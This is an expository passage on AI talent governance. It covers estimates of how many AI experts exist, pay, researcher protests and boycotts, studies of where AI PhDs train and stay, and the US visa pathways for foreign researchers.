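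Dafoe expected states to cooperate more readily when they could check compliance easily, publicly and quickly, and he thought AI looked less promising here than other fields. He suggested that cheap surveillance, analyzed by AI, might help to check agreements. Cryptography might let investigators search personal data for evidence of crime without seeing the data. Such tools could make it much easier to watch thousands of researchers. But he warned that the same surveillance would probably strengthen governments, especially authoritarian ones, against their citizens.

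### How many AI experts there were

Anyone who wanted to monitor AI researchers would first have to decide who counted as one. In 2017 Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI systems for other businesses, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills to create machine learning systems. Journalists and recruiters repeated the number widely, although it wasn't clear how the company had arrived at it. That December, the Chinese internet company Tencent put the figure at 200,000 to 300,000.

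Tencent counted a much wider group, 300,000 people. According to coverage by The Verge reposted on the technology news site Slashdot, about 200,000 of them already had jobs in various industries and the other 100,000 were still studying. Tencent gave little detail about its method. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that, in the same report, Tencent considered fewer than 1,000 people capable of steering the direction of AI research.

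Element AI published a new estimate in February 2018. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), the company searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a PhD since 2015 and whose profiles listed coding skills and mentioned terms such as "deep learning" or "computer vision." It found about 22,000 people, of whom about 3,000 were looking for work. When Element AI dropped the requirement that the PhD be recent, the total rose to as many as 90,000. The earlier figure of fewer than 10,000 had come from a search for people active at academic AI conferences over the previous seven years.

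Zwetsloot and colleagues note that Element AI judged only about a quarter of the 22,000 to know the technology well enough to help a team take it from research to application. In December 2018, Diffbot, a company that compiles information about people and organizations from the web, estimated that more than 700,000 people were skilled in machine learning.

| Estimate | People included | Number |
|---|---|---|
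| Tencent, 2017 | Those able to steer the direction of AI research | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | Those publishing papers and presenting at AI conferences | About 5,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | PhD-educated researchers able to take research into application | About 5,500 |
| Element AI, 2017 | Those active at academic AI conferences over seven years | Fewer than 10,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | Those with a PhD since 2015 and AI skills on LinkedIn | About 22,000 |
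| Element AI, 2018 | The same, with a PhD from any year | At most 90,000 |
| Tencent, 2017 | Researchers and practitioners, including students | About 300,000 |
| Diffbot, 2018 | Anyone skilled in machine learning | More than 700,000 |

A quarter of 22,000 is 5,500, and Diffbot's figure of 700,000 is about 127 times that. It is more than 700 times the size of Tencent's top group. By comparison, the IAEA and its critics differ by a factor of about eight over how much plutonium matters.

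Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that the right number depends on which AI activity is of interest. A government worried about new discoveries might watch the 5,000 people who publish and present at conferences. But it would miss many people in corporate laboratories, who have less reason to publish, and a company could hide its staff by telling them to stop publishing. A government worried about the misuse of existing methods would need something closer to Diffbot's list, but that list appears to include people with only basic machine learning skills, most of whom could not advance the field.

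New tools can also change who counts as AI talent. Zwetsloot and colleagues give the example of TensorFlow, a software package that automates parts of building a machine learning system. Such tools let AI teams hire software engineers with less specialist knowledge than their predecessors. This increased the number of people able to do the work, even though those engineers had not learned any more machine learning.

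Country figures were even less reliable. Element AI's 2018 totals, as listed by FactorDaily, put 9,010 researchers in the United States, 441 in Switzerland, 413 in China and 386 in India. China almost certainly did not have fewer AI researchers than Switzerland. Few people in China used LinkedIn, and Element AI acknowledged that its data favored Western and English-language sources. Diffbot also covered China poorly because of the country's closed-off internet. Any agreement to limit researchers would have needed a credible estimate of China's AI workforce, but Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet produced one.

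The totals also changed quickly. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Element AI's repeat survey a year later found 66 percent more AI professionals on LinkedIn, for a total of more than 36,000. New graduates are unlikely to explain most of that increase, since a PhD takes several years. Some people had probably moved in from neighboring fields, and others may only have changed how they described themselves. Element AI also counted 22,400 people who published at top AI conferences in 2018, 19 percent more than in 2017. The previous year's survey total of 22,000 was similar, but it counted people found on LinkedIn rather than people who had published at conferences.

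Element AI had a commercial reason to make experts look rare, because companies that believed they could never hire their own would be more likely to buy its services. Jean-François Gagné, its chief executive, said he wanted to persuade governments and universities to train more people, and that the shortage was holding back his own company. He expected new university programs to take at least three to four years to make a difference. The shortage may well have been real, but it was a poor basis for permanent control if universities could relieve it within a few years.

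### Pay as evidence of scarcity

High pay was the most familiar evidence that AI researchers were scarce. In 2017 the New York Times reported that specialists with a few years' experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and that the very best earned millions. Slashdot's repost describes the range as base pay, but *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) quotes a later Times article that makes clear it included company stock.

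Most people working with data and machine learning earned much less. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a survey by Kaggle, an online platform for data scientists, in which the median salary of American respondents was $110,000. The very high pay went to a much smaller group, which suggests the shortage was most severe at the top. Job advertisements also pointed to a wider shortage, with demand for deep learning skills on the recruitment site Monster.com growing more than thirtyfold between 2015 and 2017.

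Pay is still weak evidence that a few researchers controlled the pace of AI. A company may pay a researcher a great deal partly to keep her away from a competitor. Football clubs pay enormous sums for a striker who is slightly better than the next one, because a few extra goals can decide a championship. If he retired, his club might lose the title, but people would play just as much football. Similarly, a researcher could be worth millions to Google without much affecting how fast AI advances worldwide.

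By 2025 the offers were much larger. That June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, disputed this, telling employees that only a few people in senior roles were getting offers that large. If Altman's figure was right, one bonus equaled 200 years of pay at the top of the 2017 range. Offers like these show that companies still saw large differences between the best researchers and the rest. But the companies were also spending heavily on compute, so the offers do not show whether talent or compute was limiting progress.

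### Researchers who refuse

Scarcity might also let researchers control AI themselves. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose aims they disagreed with. Because there were too few of them to meet demand, he said, "researchers individually have a lot of power."

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, developed this idea into an argument about bargaining. A side in a dispute has power if it can harm the other side and withstand harm itself. An AI company that loses its specialists can't easily replace them, and its products need constant maintenance. A specialist who resigns can usually find another well-paid job. Belfield thought these conditions helped explain why protests by AI workers had sometimes succeeded.

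This kind of control avoids some of the problems of counting, because employees often know what they are working on and who the customer is without an inspector having to find out. But Belfield pointed out that many technology companies make staff sign nondisclosure agreements, which can stop them from speaking publicly even after they leave. Few technology workers belonged to a union, so most had no established way to bargain together.

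The best-known protest took place at Google. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone video. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the project in April. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. In October Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large military cloud computing contract.

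The employees changed what Google did, but they did not end Project Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, took over much of the work, and the Pentagon later expanded the program. Belfield's analysis helps explain why the same kind of protest was less likely to work at Palantir. He argued that Google was vulnerable to protest because it depends on the public using its services, while Palantir relies on a few large clients. Google removed its promise on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

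It is also hard to tell how much the scarcity of elite researchers contributed. The 3,000 signatories included many kinds of employee, and Google had its public reputation to consider too. The largest protest at the company that year was a one-day walkout by 20,000 employees and contractors over sexual harassment. It helped end forced arbitration, a rule that had kept full-time staff from taking such complaints to court. A large, public protest can evidently change a company's policy even when most of the protesters are not rare experts.

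The academic boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, involved far fewer people. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced they would not collaborate with any part of the university. They were concerned that one of its research centers was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a human decision. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

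The boycott worked within days. Its organizers asked only for a public commitment, which KAIST could give without canceling any weapons project it had acknowledged, so there was no canceled project for anyone else to take over. The boycott did not restrict Hanwha, which could still hire its own engineers or look for another university.

Campaigners for an international ban had more supporters but achieved less. Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, and researchers helped put the subject on the agenda of the United Nations forum that deals with landmines and blinding lasers. Belfield credited them with this but acknowledged that they had neither secured a ban nor blocked military research. Governments can ignore researchers more easily than a university that depends on foreign collaborators can, particularly if other researchers are willing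 to do the work.

Belfield also described AI workers as a "veto player", meaning that their agreement was needed to change the status quo. In his account, the leading American AI organizations did little research on autonomous weapons, and this could change only if the government, company managers and employees all accepted it. Maven shows a weakness in this argument, because Google's employees had something close to a veto over Google, but the government didn't need Google in particular. To stop the work altogether, enough specialists at every capable company would have had to refuse it.

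In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. Such resignations put pressure on an employer, but they are individual choices, and the employer may replace the person who leaves with someone who has fewer objections.

Belfield was cautious about whether AI workers would keep their bargaining power. More students were earning AI degrees, which would weaken that power unless demand grew as fast. Companies might also shift from research toward applying known methods, which requires more common skills. He thought a larger community might be less united, since its members would not all have spent years at the same small conferences. His analysis focused on the United States and Europe. If researchers in other countries could not protest safely,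 refusals to work would restrain some governments much more than others.

Belfield was later a corresponding author on the paper in which Sastry and colleagues argued for controlling compute. That does not contradict his 2020 work, because he was then asking what employees could get their employers to do, rather than what a government could regulate.

AI workers have continued to organize. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Slowing the development of the most advanced AI is a much larger request than giving up one military contract. A company that slowed down alone could fall behind its competitors, so employees would need to pressure several companies at once.

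Signing a letter is also very different from refusing to work. If all the signatories did refuse, the effect would depend on who they were. They outnumber the whole group that Tencent in 2017 thought could steer AI research, but their number is less than 0.2 percent of Diffbot's count a year later. A thousand of the people who design and train the leading models could probably delay their employers a great deal, while companies could replace a thousand less specialized employees much more easily.

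## CSET's measurements of where AI researchers trained and worked, 2019 to 2021

Element AI, Tencent and Diffbot disagreed about the number of AI experts in the world because they counted different people. From 2019, CSET researchers in Washington studied narrower groups that anyone could identify from public records, such as recent PhDs from leading universities, and tracked where they went to work. This method can't produce a world total, but it can show which countries train researchers, which employ them and how often they move. A government would need at least this information to limit AI through its researchers.

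### The research agenda of September 2019

CSET opened at Georgetown in January 2019 and planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing. Its AI workforce research agenda, led by Remco Zwetsloot, followed that September. Its first priority was to map where AI talent and AI research were located. Zwetsloot and colleagues wanted to know what skills AI teams used, how many people had those skills, where these people came from and who employed them. They also wanted to measure the stock of researchers (the number in a country at one time) and the talent flow (their movement between countries for study and work).

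The stated purpose was to assess the capabilities of countries and companies and monitor trends. An arms inspector would ask similar questions, but none of the agenda's five research priorities concerned an international limit on AI.

Zwetsloot and colleagues began with official statistics. Among computer scientists working in the United States, 59 percent of those with PhDs and 51 percent of those with master's degrees were born abroad. Among PhD students in computer science, information science and computer engineering in 2017, 62 percent were "non-resident aliens", roughly meaning foreigners in the country on temporary visas.

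The 59 percent includes immigrants who have become American citizens, while the 62 percent excludes foreign students with green cards. More than half of the teaching and research staff in computing and engineering at American universities were born abroad, and around half of those had become citizens. A visa rule could affect most of the foreign students, but not the professors who had become citizens.

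Existing data also suggested that about 75 percent of people who held temporary visas during a PhD in computer science or engineering stayed in the United States for at least ten years. The rate was about 85 percent for students from India and China, and 60 to 70 percent for students from allied countries. But most people with these degrees don't work on AI, so CSET collected its own data.

### Following 2,000 careers

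Many people in Washington believed that the United States was training China's AI researchers and then losing them. In 2018 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit reported that "nearly all" Chinese graduate students in science and engineering left after finishing their degrees. Zwetsloot examined the evidence for this belief in *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, a Good Authority article for a general audience. People who feared an exodus usually cited China's Ministry of Education, which reported that eight students returned to China for every ten who went abroad in 2018, compared with one in ten in the early 2000s.

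Zwetsloot pointed out that the ministry counted Chinese students in every country, at every level and in every subject, and that nobody outside the ministry knew how it had gathered the numbers. The ratio also compares different groups of students, since most who came home in 2018 had left in earlier years.

CSET published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* in December 2019. The report covers about 2,000 people who graduated between 2014 and 2018 from 20 universities that U.S. News & World Report ranked highest for AI, including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. To identify AI graduates, the researchers searched for dissertations containing any of 100 keywords likely to appear in AI research and removed false matches by hand. They then used the graduates' CVs to record where each person had worked since finishing.

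A stay rate is the share of foreign graduates who are still in the country of study a given number of years after their degree:

stay rate after t years = foreign graduates still in the country after t years ÷ all foreign graduates who finished at least t years ago

The five-year rate must depend on far fewer than 2,000 people, because in December 2019 only the earliest graduates in the sample had been out for five years. Someone who graduated in 2018, for example, can count toward the rate just after graduation but not the five-year rate.

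CSET found that around 90 percent of foreign AI PhDs took a job in the United States after graduating, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The rates were above 90 percent for students from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and about 75 percent for Europeans. The five-year rate for Chinese graduates was 91 percent. CSET later publicized this figure when Foreign Policy magazine used it to argue that China was sending its brightest AI scientists to America permanently.

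Most of those who left went to American allies and partners such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and less than 20 percent went to China. Since less than 20 percent of foreign PhDs had left within five years, less than about 4 percent of them went to China in that time.

CSET also found no sign that the stay rate was falling. About the same share of graduates stayed immediately after their degree in 2018 as in 2014. Two long-running surveys, by the National Science Foundation and the Computing Research Association, showed no recent drop in the share of graduates who wanted to stay. In every year from 2005 to 2018, only about 10 percent of Chinese PhDs in computer science planned to leave. Graduates' plans are weaker evidence than what they went on to do, but in this case the two were similar.

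These results are hard to reconcile with the Defense Innovation Unit's claim, at least for PhDs. But PhDs made up only 5 percent of the international students who earned AI-related degrees in the United States. Master's graduates made up 79 percent, or about 44,000 people a year, and no survey tracked what they did afterward. Some news coverage did not distinguish PhDs from other graduates. Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019) reported that 80 percent of "international students" stayed, which would be a much larger claim than CSET had made.

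For studying elite researchers, the restriction to American universities matters more than the restriction to PhDs, since a PhD was the usual route to research jobs. The data excluded anyone who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then joined a Chinese company, however good a researcher she was. CSET could therefore estimate how many American-trained researchers had gone to China, but not how many researchers China had.

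### What graduates told CSET

CVs record where people went but not why, so CSET surveyed the same kind of graduates between November 2019 and January 2020. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot began with nearly 3,500 people who had written AI dissertations, found email addresses for 2,325 of them, and received 254 complete replies, a response rate of 11 percent (*Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, 2020).

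Of the respondents, 83 percent worked in the United States. Aiken and colleagues note that this is similar to the earlier study's finding that 82 to 92 percent stayed over the five years after a PhD. But the earlier figure was for foreign graduates, and 58 percent of the survey's respondents were American citizens, most of whom would be expected to work in the United States. Of the roughly 110 respondents who weren't citizens, 76 worked there, or about 70 percent. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to nearly 80 percent. The survey is therefore weaker support for the 2019 stay rates than it first appears.

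The survey also had trouble reaching graduates in China. Among the graduates whose email addresses CSET couldn't find, 17 percent worked in China, compared with 1 percent of those whose addresses it could find. If these percentages apply to everyone in the two groups, about 220 of the 3,500 graduates were in China, and CSET had working addresses for only around 23 of them. The 2019 stay rates would be too high if graduates in China were also less likely to have a CV online.

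Academics were also easier to reach than company staff. They made up 54 percent of respondents, although the career histories had shown only 34 percent of graduates in academia and 60 percent in the private sector.

Of the non-citizens working in the United States, 60 percent had experienced significant difficulties with its immigration system. Only 12 percent of those working as foreigners elsewhere reported such problems with their host country, though that group had just 24 people. Still, 74 percent of the temporary residents in the United States planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. A high stay rate therefore doesn't show that staying was easy, and some graduates might have left if they had wanted American jobs less.

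Immigration was often a secondary reason for the 43 respondents who had left. Sixty percent called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to their decision, and 57 percent said the same of family obligations, over which governments have little influence. Only 33 percent, or about 14 people, called the American immigration system extremely relevant.

On average, respondents put their chance of moving to another country at 24 percent within three years and 44 percent at some point in their careers. Eighty-six percent said they were not at all likely to move to China, but 15 of the 21 respondents born there (71 percent) saw some likelihood of returning eventually. The sample is small, and "some likelihood" may mean very little, but the result suggests that a graduate who is still in America after five years hasn't necessarily settled there.

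### Researchers outside the United States

A second survey, reported in *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), included people who had never studied in America. The team wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published in 2018 or, in fewer cases, 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. They received 524 responses (17 percent) in September and October 2019. Allan Dafoe, who had earlier asked whether anyone could measure the inputs to AI, was one of the survey's seven authors.

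Surveyed researchers named the countries they thought they had a greater than 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58 percent named the United States, 35 percent Britain, 28 percent Canada, 25 percent Switzerland and 16 percent France. Only 22 percent of the whole sample lived outside the United States and saw no more than a 25 percent chance of moving there. Few researchers overall named China, but 53 percent of those who had taken their first degree there did.

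Even in the United States, only 37 percent of residents chose none of the countries listed. The other 63 percent each put their chance of moving abroad at 25 percent or more. If these answers were accurate forecasts, at least 16 percent of the American group should have left within three years. This prediction is hard to test fairly because the survey took place a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, which closed many borders. Respondents may also have overestimated their chances of moving because a move is much easier to imagine than to carry out.

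Professional opportunities mattered to 91 percent of respondents when they considered moving, ahead of lifestyle and culture (79 percent), the political climate (66 percent) and personal relationships (60 percent). Slightly less than half mentioned ease of immigration. If jobs and laboratories draw researchers more strongly than visas do, a country can gain researchers by building better laboratories, even while another country tries to keep them.

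The sample is better suited to studying elite researchers than CSET's lists of graduates, because everyone in it had recently had a peer-reviewed paper accepted at a leading conference. It covers China poorly, since only 21 respondents lived there. Like the earlier head counts, it also misses people working on unpublished systems at companies.

The conference papers and most CVs do not state an author's nationality, so researchers commonly use the country of the first degree instead. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that this method misclassified up to 20 percent of people in an earlier sample of AI talent. For example, a student from Shanghai who went to college in Michigan would be counted as American. "Chinese-origin" in the conference data therefore means someone with a first degree from China, and the number of researchers born there may be somewhat different.

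### MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker

MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, used conference papers to estimate where leading researchers came from and where they worked. Its Global AI Talent Tracker, first published in 2020, sampled 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019. The conference accepted about 20 percent of submissions, so MacroPolo treated its authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. It looked up the country of each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer, so it didn't need researchers to reply to a survey.

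MacroPolo repeated the exercise with authors at NeurIPS 2022. The results for both years appear in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, and the Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest* (2024).

| Share of sampled authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
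| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their country of origin | 55% | 42% |

In 2019, more than half of these authors worked or studied at American institutions, but only 31 percent of that group had a first degree from an American university. Another 27 percent had earned theirs in China, 11 percent in India and 11 percent in Europe.

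By 2022 the United States no longer had a majority of this group, so any attempt to restrain AI by covering most of the group would have needed at least one other country. The United States and China together had 70 percent of the authors in both years, so the change was mainly a shift from the United States to China.

If the field grew quickly, American institutions could have employed more leading researchers than before even though their share fell. The tracker misses company researchers who don't publish, so it would have become less reliable as companies grew more secretive.

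### Where 100 Chinese researchers were six years later

Sheehan, who had helped create the tracker and later moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, returned to the 2019 sample with Zhuang. They looked up the whereabouts in 2025 of the 100 researchers in it who had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019.

Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese companies or universities and 3 were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Over the previous six years, Chinese scientists in the United States had faced visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

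If the same proportion left each year, the annual loss was

1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 percent. With only 100 people, chance alone could easily have produced this result from a true rate of anywhere between about 1.3 and 3.9 percent.

CSET's 2019 study gives a similar rate for people who had already started work. Around 90 percent of foreign PhDs took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent were still there five years later. A fall from 90 to 80 percent over five years would be a loss of 2.3 percent a year, so the true loss was probably a little smaller. Chinese graduates had a five-year stay rate of 91 percent, which is an average loss of 1.9 percent a year after the degree. The Carnegie result is slightly worse than that, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

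Comparing the two samples closely is also risky because they were drawn differently. CSET followed new PhDs from graduation, which is when many people leave. Sheehan and Zhuang's Carnegie study started with people at American institutions in 2019, including established professors who had already decided to stay and students who had not yet had to decide. CSET also included every foreign nationality, while everyone in the Carnegie sample was of Chinese origin. That helps to explain why 10 of Carnegie's 13 leavers went to China, compared with fewer than one in five of CSET's. Many of CSET's leavers were presumably Europeans, Canadians or Koreans going home.

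Sheehan and Zhuang describe the result as good news for American competitiveness, and perhaps surprising. It is more mixed as evidence about control, because the few who left were unusually important. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to found Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best models that anyone can download. Many American startups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models.

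A stay rate gives Yang the same weight as every other researcher it counts. But researchers differ so much that losing ten of them could matter a great deal or hardly at all, and in 2019 it would have been difficult to predict which. Losses of uranium are easier to assess, because one kilogram at a given enrichment is as useful as another.

### Stay rates over fifteen years

CSET's career histories and the Carnegie follow-up both cover only a small part of a research career, which may last forty years. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed science and engineering PhDs for much longer in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*. They used machine learning to match people who wrote dissertations at American universities between 1980 and 2019 with their later publications, and inferred where each person lived from the institution named on the papers.

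About 10 percent of the graduates had left the United States within 5 years, 20 percent within 10 and 25 percent within 15. Among those whose dissertations concerned AI, between 20 and 30 percent had left within 15 years. These shares include Americans, so the rate among foreign graduates must have been higher. In every group, the number who had left within 15 years was about half the number of foreign nationals. If nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates had left within 15 years and about a quarter within 5.

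That is much less encouraging for the United States than CSET's expectation that stay rates would remain high after the first five years. OODA Loop's *Opportunities for Advantage* summarizes a later CSET brief with a more favorable number. In February 2017, roughly 77 percent of international science and engineering PhDs who had graduated between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States. Some had graduated only two years earlier, which raises the average but probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

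Shvadron and colleagues measured only graduates with at least five later publications, so someone who joined Google and stopped publishing would not be counted. If graduates who moved abroad were more likely to become professors and keep publishing, the study would overstate how many left. CSET's brief used a federal survey that undercounts those who left because, as Shvadron and colleagues point out, it samples fewer of the graduates who live abroad, and those people are less likely to answer. The true long-term rate for foreign graduates is probably between the two estimates.

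The next round of the federal survey, in 2019, was even less useful because Chinese and Indian graduates answered less often, and the resulting bias kept CSET from getting reliable stay rates for individual countries. Nobody knew why fewer of them had answered. American officials probably most wanted an accurate figure for China, which the voluntary survey could no longer provide.

To see who benefits when a scientist leaves, Shvadron and colleagues also counted patent citations, a rough measure of where companies use research. American patent owners made about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to work that emigrants published before leaving, and about 50 percent of those to work they published afterward. The destination country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent. A scientist's move therefore changes where companies apply her work, but American companies still use much of it.

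### Fewer arrivals and steady stay rates

Stay rates don't count people who never came to the United States. In 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues noticed early signs that more foreign students were turning down American colleges. In 2016, 14 percent of American colleges reported that foreign students had turned down places in order to study at home, and 19 percent reported losing students to a third country. In 2018, the figures were 39 and 59 percent.

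Graduate programs in computer science still enrolled slightly more international students in both of those years, perhaps because they had far more applicants than places. In 2017, Berkeley's doctoral program in electrical engineering and computer science received more than 2,500 applications and took 38 new students. A program like that can lose many applicants and still fill every place, though it may lose some of the ones it most wanted.

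MacroPolo's data suggest a larger shift among Chinese researchers. In 2019, 37 percent of the sampled authors with a first degree from China worked at Chinese institutions, and almost everyone at those institutions had a Chinese first degree. If Chinese institutions still had almost no one with a foreign first degree in 2022, the table implies that about 60 percent of Chinese-origin authors worked in China by then (28 divided by 47). Some had returned from abroad, but Sheehan and Zhuang think more were choosing not to leave. The shift was weaker among leading Indian researchers, nearly all of whom worked abroad in 2019. By 2022, a fifth worked in India.

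Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports a 2025 analysis by Zeki Data, a commercial data company, which found that the number of top AI people entering the United States now only matched the number leaving. A figure attributed to Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual collection of AI statistics, is that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. That fall is far steeper than the conference samples or CSET's data would suggest, and the figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

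Its meaning would also depend on whether it refers to everyone who arrives or to arrivals minus departures. Suppose 1,000 researchers used to arrive each year and 500 left, for a net gain of 500. If arrivals fell to 555 and departures stayed the same, the net gain would be 55, a drop of 89 percent, even though arrivals had fallen by less than half.

But even an 89 percent fall in arrivals themselves would be compatible with the Carnegie result, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in America in 2019. A student who stayed in Beijing in 2023 could not affect their count. A fall in arrivals might even raise the stay rate, if those who still came were the most determined to settle.

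The number of foreign researchers in a country changes much more slowly than the number arriving. If 2.3 percent of them leave each year, then

researchers next year = 0.977 × researchers this year + new arrivals.

Suppose a country has 10,000 foreign researchers and 1,000 more arrive each year, while 97.7 percent of those already there stay from one year to the next. After ten years it would have about 17,000. If arrivals were 89 percent lower from the start, at 110 a year, it would have about 8,900, even though the same percentage stayed each year.

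## Visas as a means to attract researchers or shut them out

Visa rules affect how many foreign researchers come to a country and how many stay. A government can admit researchers to strengthen its own universities and companies, which may also weaken the country they leave, or it can refuse them to keep what they would have learned from reaching a rival. Both arguments can apply to the same person. A university may see a gifted Chinese student as a future professor, while a security official worries that she will take American methods home.

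### One student's route through American law

Suppose a student from Hyderabad, India, is admitted to an American doctoral program in machine learning. *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules she would have faced, and the main steps are still the same.

A foreign student who comes to the United States for a doctorate first needs an F-1 visa. The law doesn't cap the number of these visas, but a consular officer can refuse her or send her application to other agencies for a security review. After her doctorate she can work for up to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which also has no cap on numbers. OPT is based on a regulation, not an act of Congress, so an administration could try to abolish it on its own.

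To stay longer she will probably need an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Companies can bring in only 85,000 new H-1B workers a year, including 20,000 places for people with an American master's degree or doctorate. Employers apply for far more, so the government holds a lottery. One large technology company told CSET that it usually won places for 50 to 60 percent of the people it entered. OPT gives the student up to three tries. If her chance is 50 percent each year, her chance of winning at least once is

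1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 0.875,

so about one graduate in eight would lose all three times. Universities are exempt from the limit, and she could avoid the lottery altogether by becoming a professor.

The last step is a green card, which gives permanent residence and, usually after five years, the right to apply for citizenship. The government can issue about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year. Spouses and children count toward that number, and in 2017 they received 54 percent of the green cards in the three main categories. No country's citizens can receive more than 7 percent of the family and employment green cards in a year, which severely restricts Indians. *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2021), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a projected wait of 84 years for an Indian with a science or engineering doctorate and a new job offer.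 She could keep extending her H-1B while she waited.

| Step | Annual limit | How the government can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Student visa (F-1) | None | A consular officer refuses the visa or holds it for a security review |
| Work after the degree (OPT) | None | The administration changes the regulation |
| Skilled-worker visa (H-1B) | 85,000, with universities exempt | The employer loses the lottery, or an official rejects its petition |
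| Green card through work | About 140,000, including families | The applicant waits in a queue, or an official rejects the case |

Officials can change how often visas are denied without any new law. Axios' *Immigration policy could handicap the U.S. in the AI talent race* (2019) cites an analysis by the National Foundation for American Policy, which found that the government denied 6 percent of employment-based visa claims in 2015 and was on track to deny nearly a third in 2019. The foundation later put the H-1B denial rate for new employment at 21 percent for all of 2019 and 2 percent for 2022, though Congress had not changed the rules in between.

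Elite researchers can also qualify for the American O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability". There is no annual limit on these visas, and holders can renew them indefinitely. But applicants need extensive evidence, such as major awards and publications, and most employers preferred not to rely on the O-1. Arnold and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people with significant AI skills entered on it each year, compared with several thousand on the H-1B.

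A government can also learn a lot from visa files about who works where. An H-1B visa is tied to a particular employer and job, and changing either takes time and money. Foreign PhDs who needed a visa were as likely as Americans to apply for jobs at startups and to receive offers, but 56 percent less likely to work at one, according to research that Arnold and colleagues cite. A government could use the files to list many of the foreign AI staff at its large companies. But the list would exclude citizens, and people would drop off it as they became permanent residents.

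### The case for letting more researchers in

Arnold and colleagues wanted Congress to exempt graduates of top AI programs, along with AI researchers and entrepreneurs, from the limits on H-1B visas and green cards. They pointed out that AI specialists competed for places with workers in routine occupations, and that several less strategic industries already had special treatment. They also wanted the government to keep Optional Practical Training (OPT) and drop a plan to put a time limit on student visas. The Trump administration proposed a time limit again in August 2025, generally four years, although an American doctorate often takes five or six.

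*Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent* (Huang and Arnold, 2020) compared the United States with Britain, Canada, France and Australia. The other four countries had all passed major immigration reforms in the previous five years to attract technical workers, and none had a formal limit on permanent residence. Canada could issue a work permit in two weeks. France gave foreign graduates a year to find a job or start a company, after which they could qualify for a renewable four-year residence permit.

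Not all of the reforms worked. Australia let foreign PhDs stay for four years after graduating, but in one study up to 56 percent of people on its graduate visa were unemployed or working outside their field. Many employers preferred to hire permanent residents. The four countries' entrepreneur visas had also mostly failed, because of long delays or unrealistic definitions of business success.

Canada probably gained at America's expense. Kollol Das, a machine learning specialist from India, had job offers in New York and Toronto in 2018 and immediately chose Toronto. His move took less than two months, whereas the H-1B process could have taken more than six. Zwetsloot reports that American companies and universities lost more than 20,000 workers to Canada between 2017 and 2019. That total covers skilled workers of all kinds, few of whom can have been elite AI researchers. Canada also set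 limits, capping the number of new foreign students in 2024.

In his 2021 report, Zwetsloot explicitly argued for admitting foreign researchers as a way to compete with China. He projected that by 2025 China would produce about 77,000 PhDs a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), compared with 40,000 in the United States. The United States could not match China's numbers, but it could recruit from the whole world, and surveys suggested that foreign scientists were far more willing to move there than to China. The head of a Chinese Communist Party group on talent policy complained that China lost more top talent than any other country.

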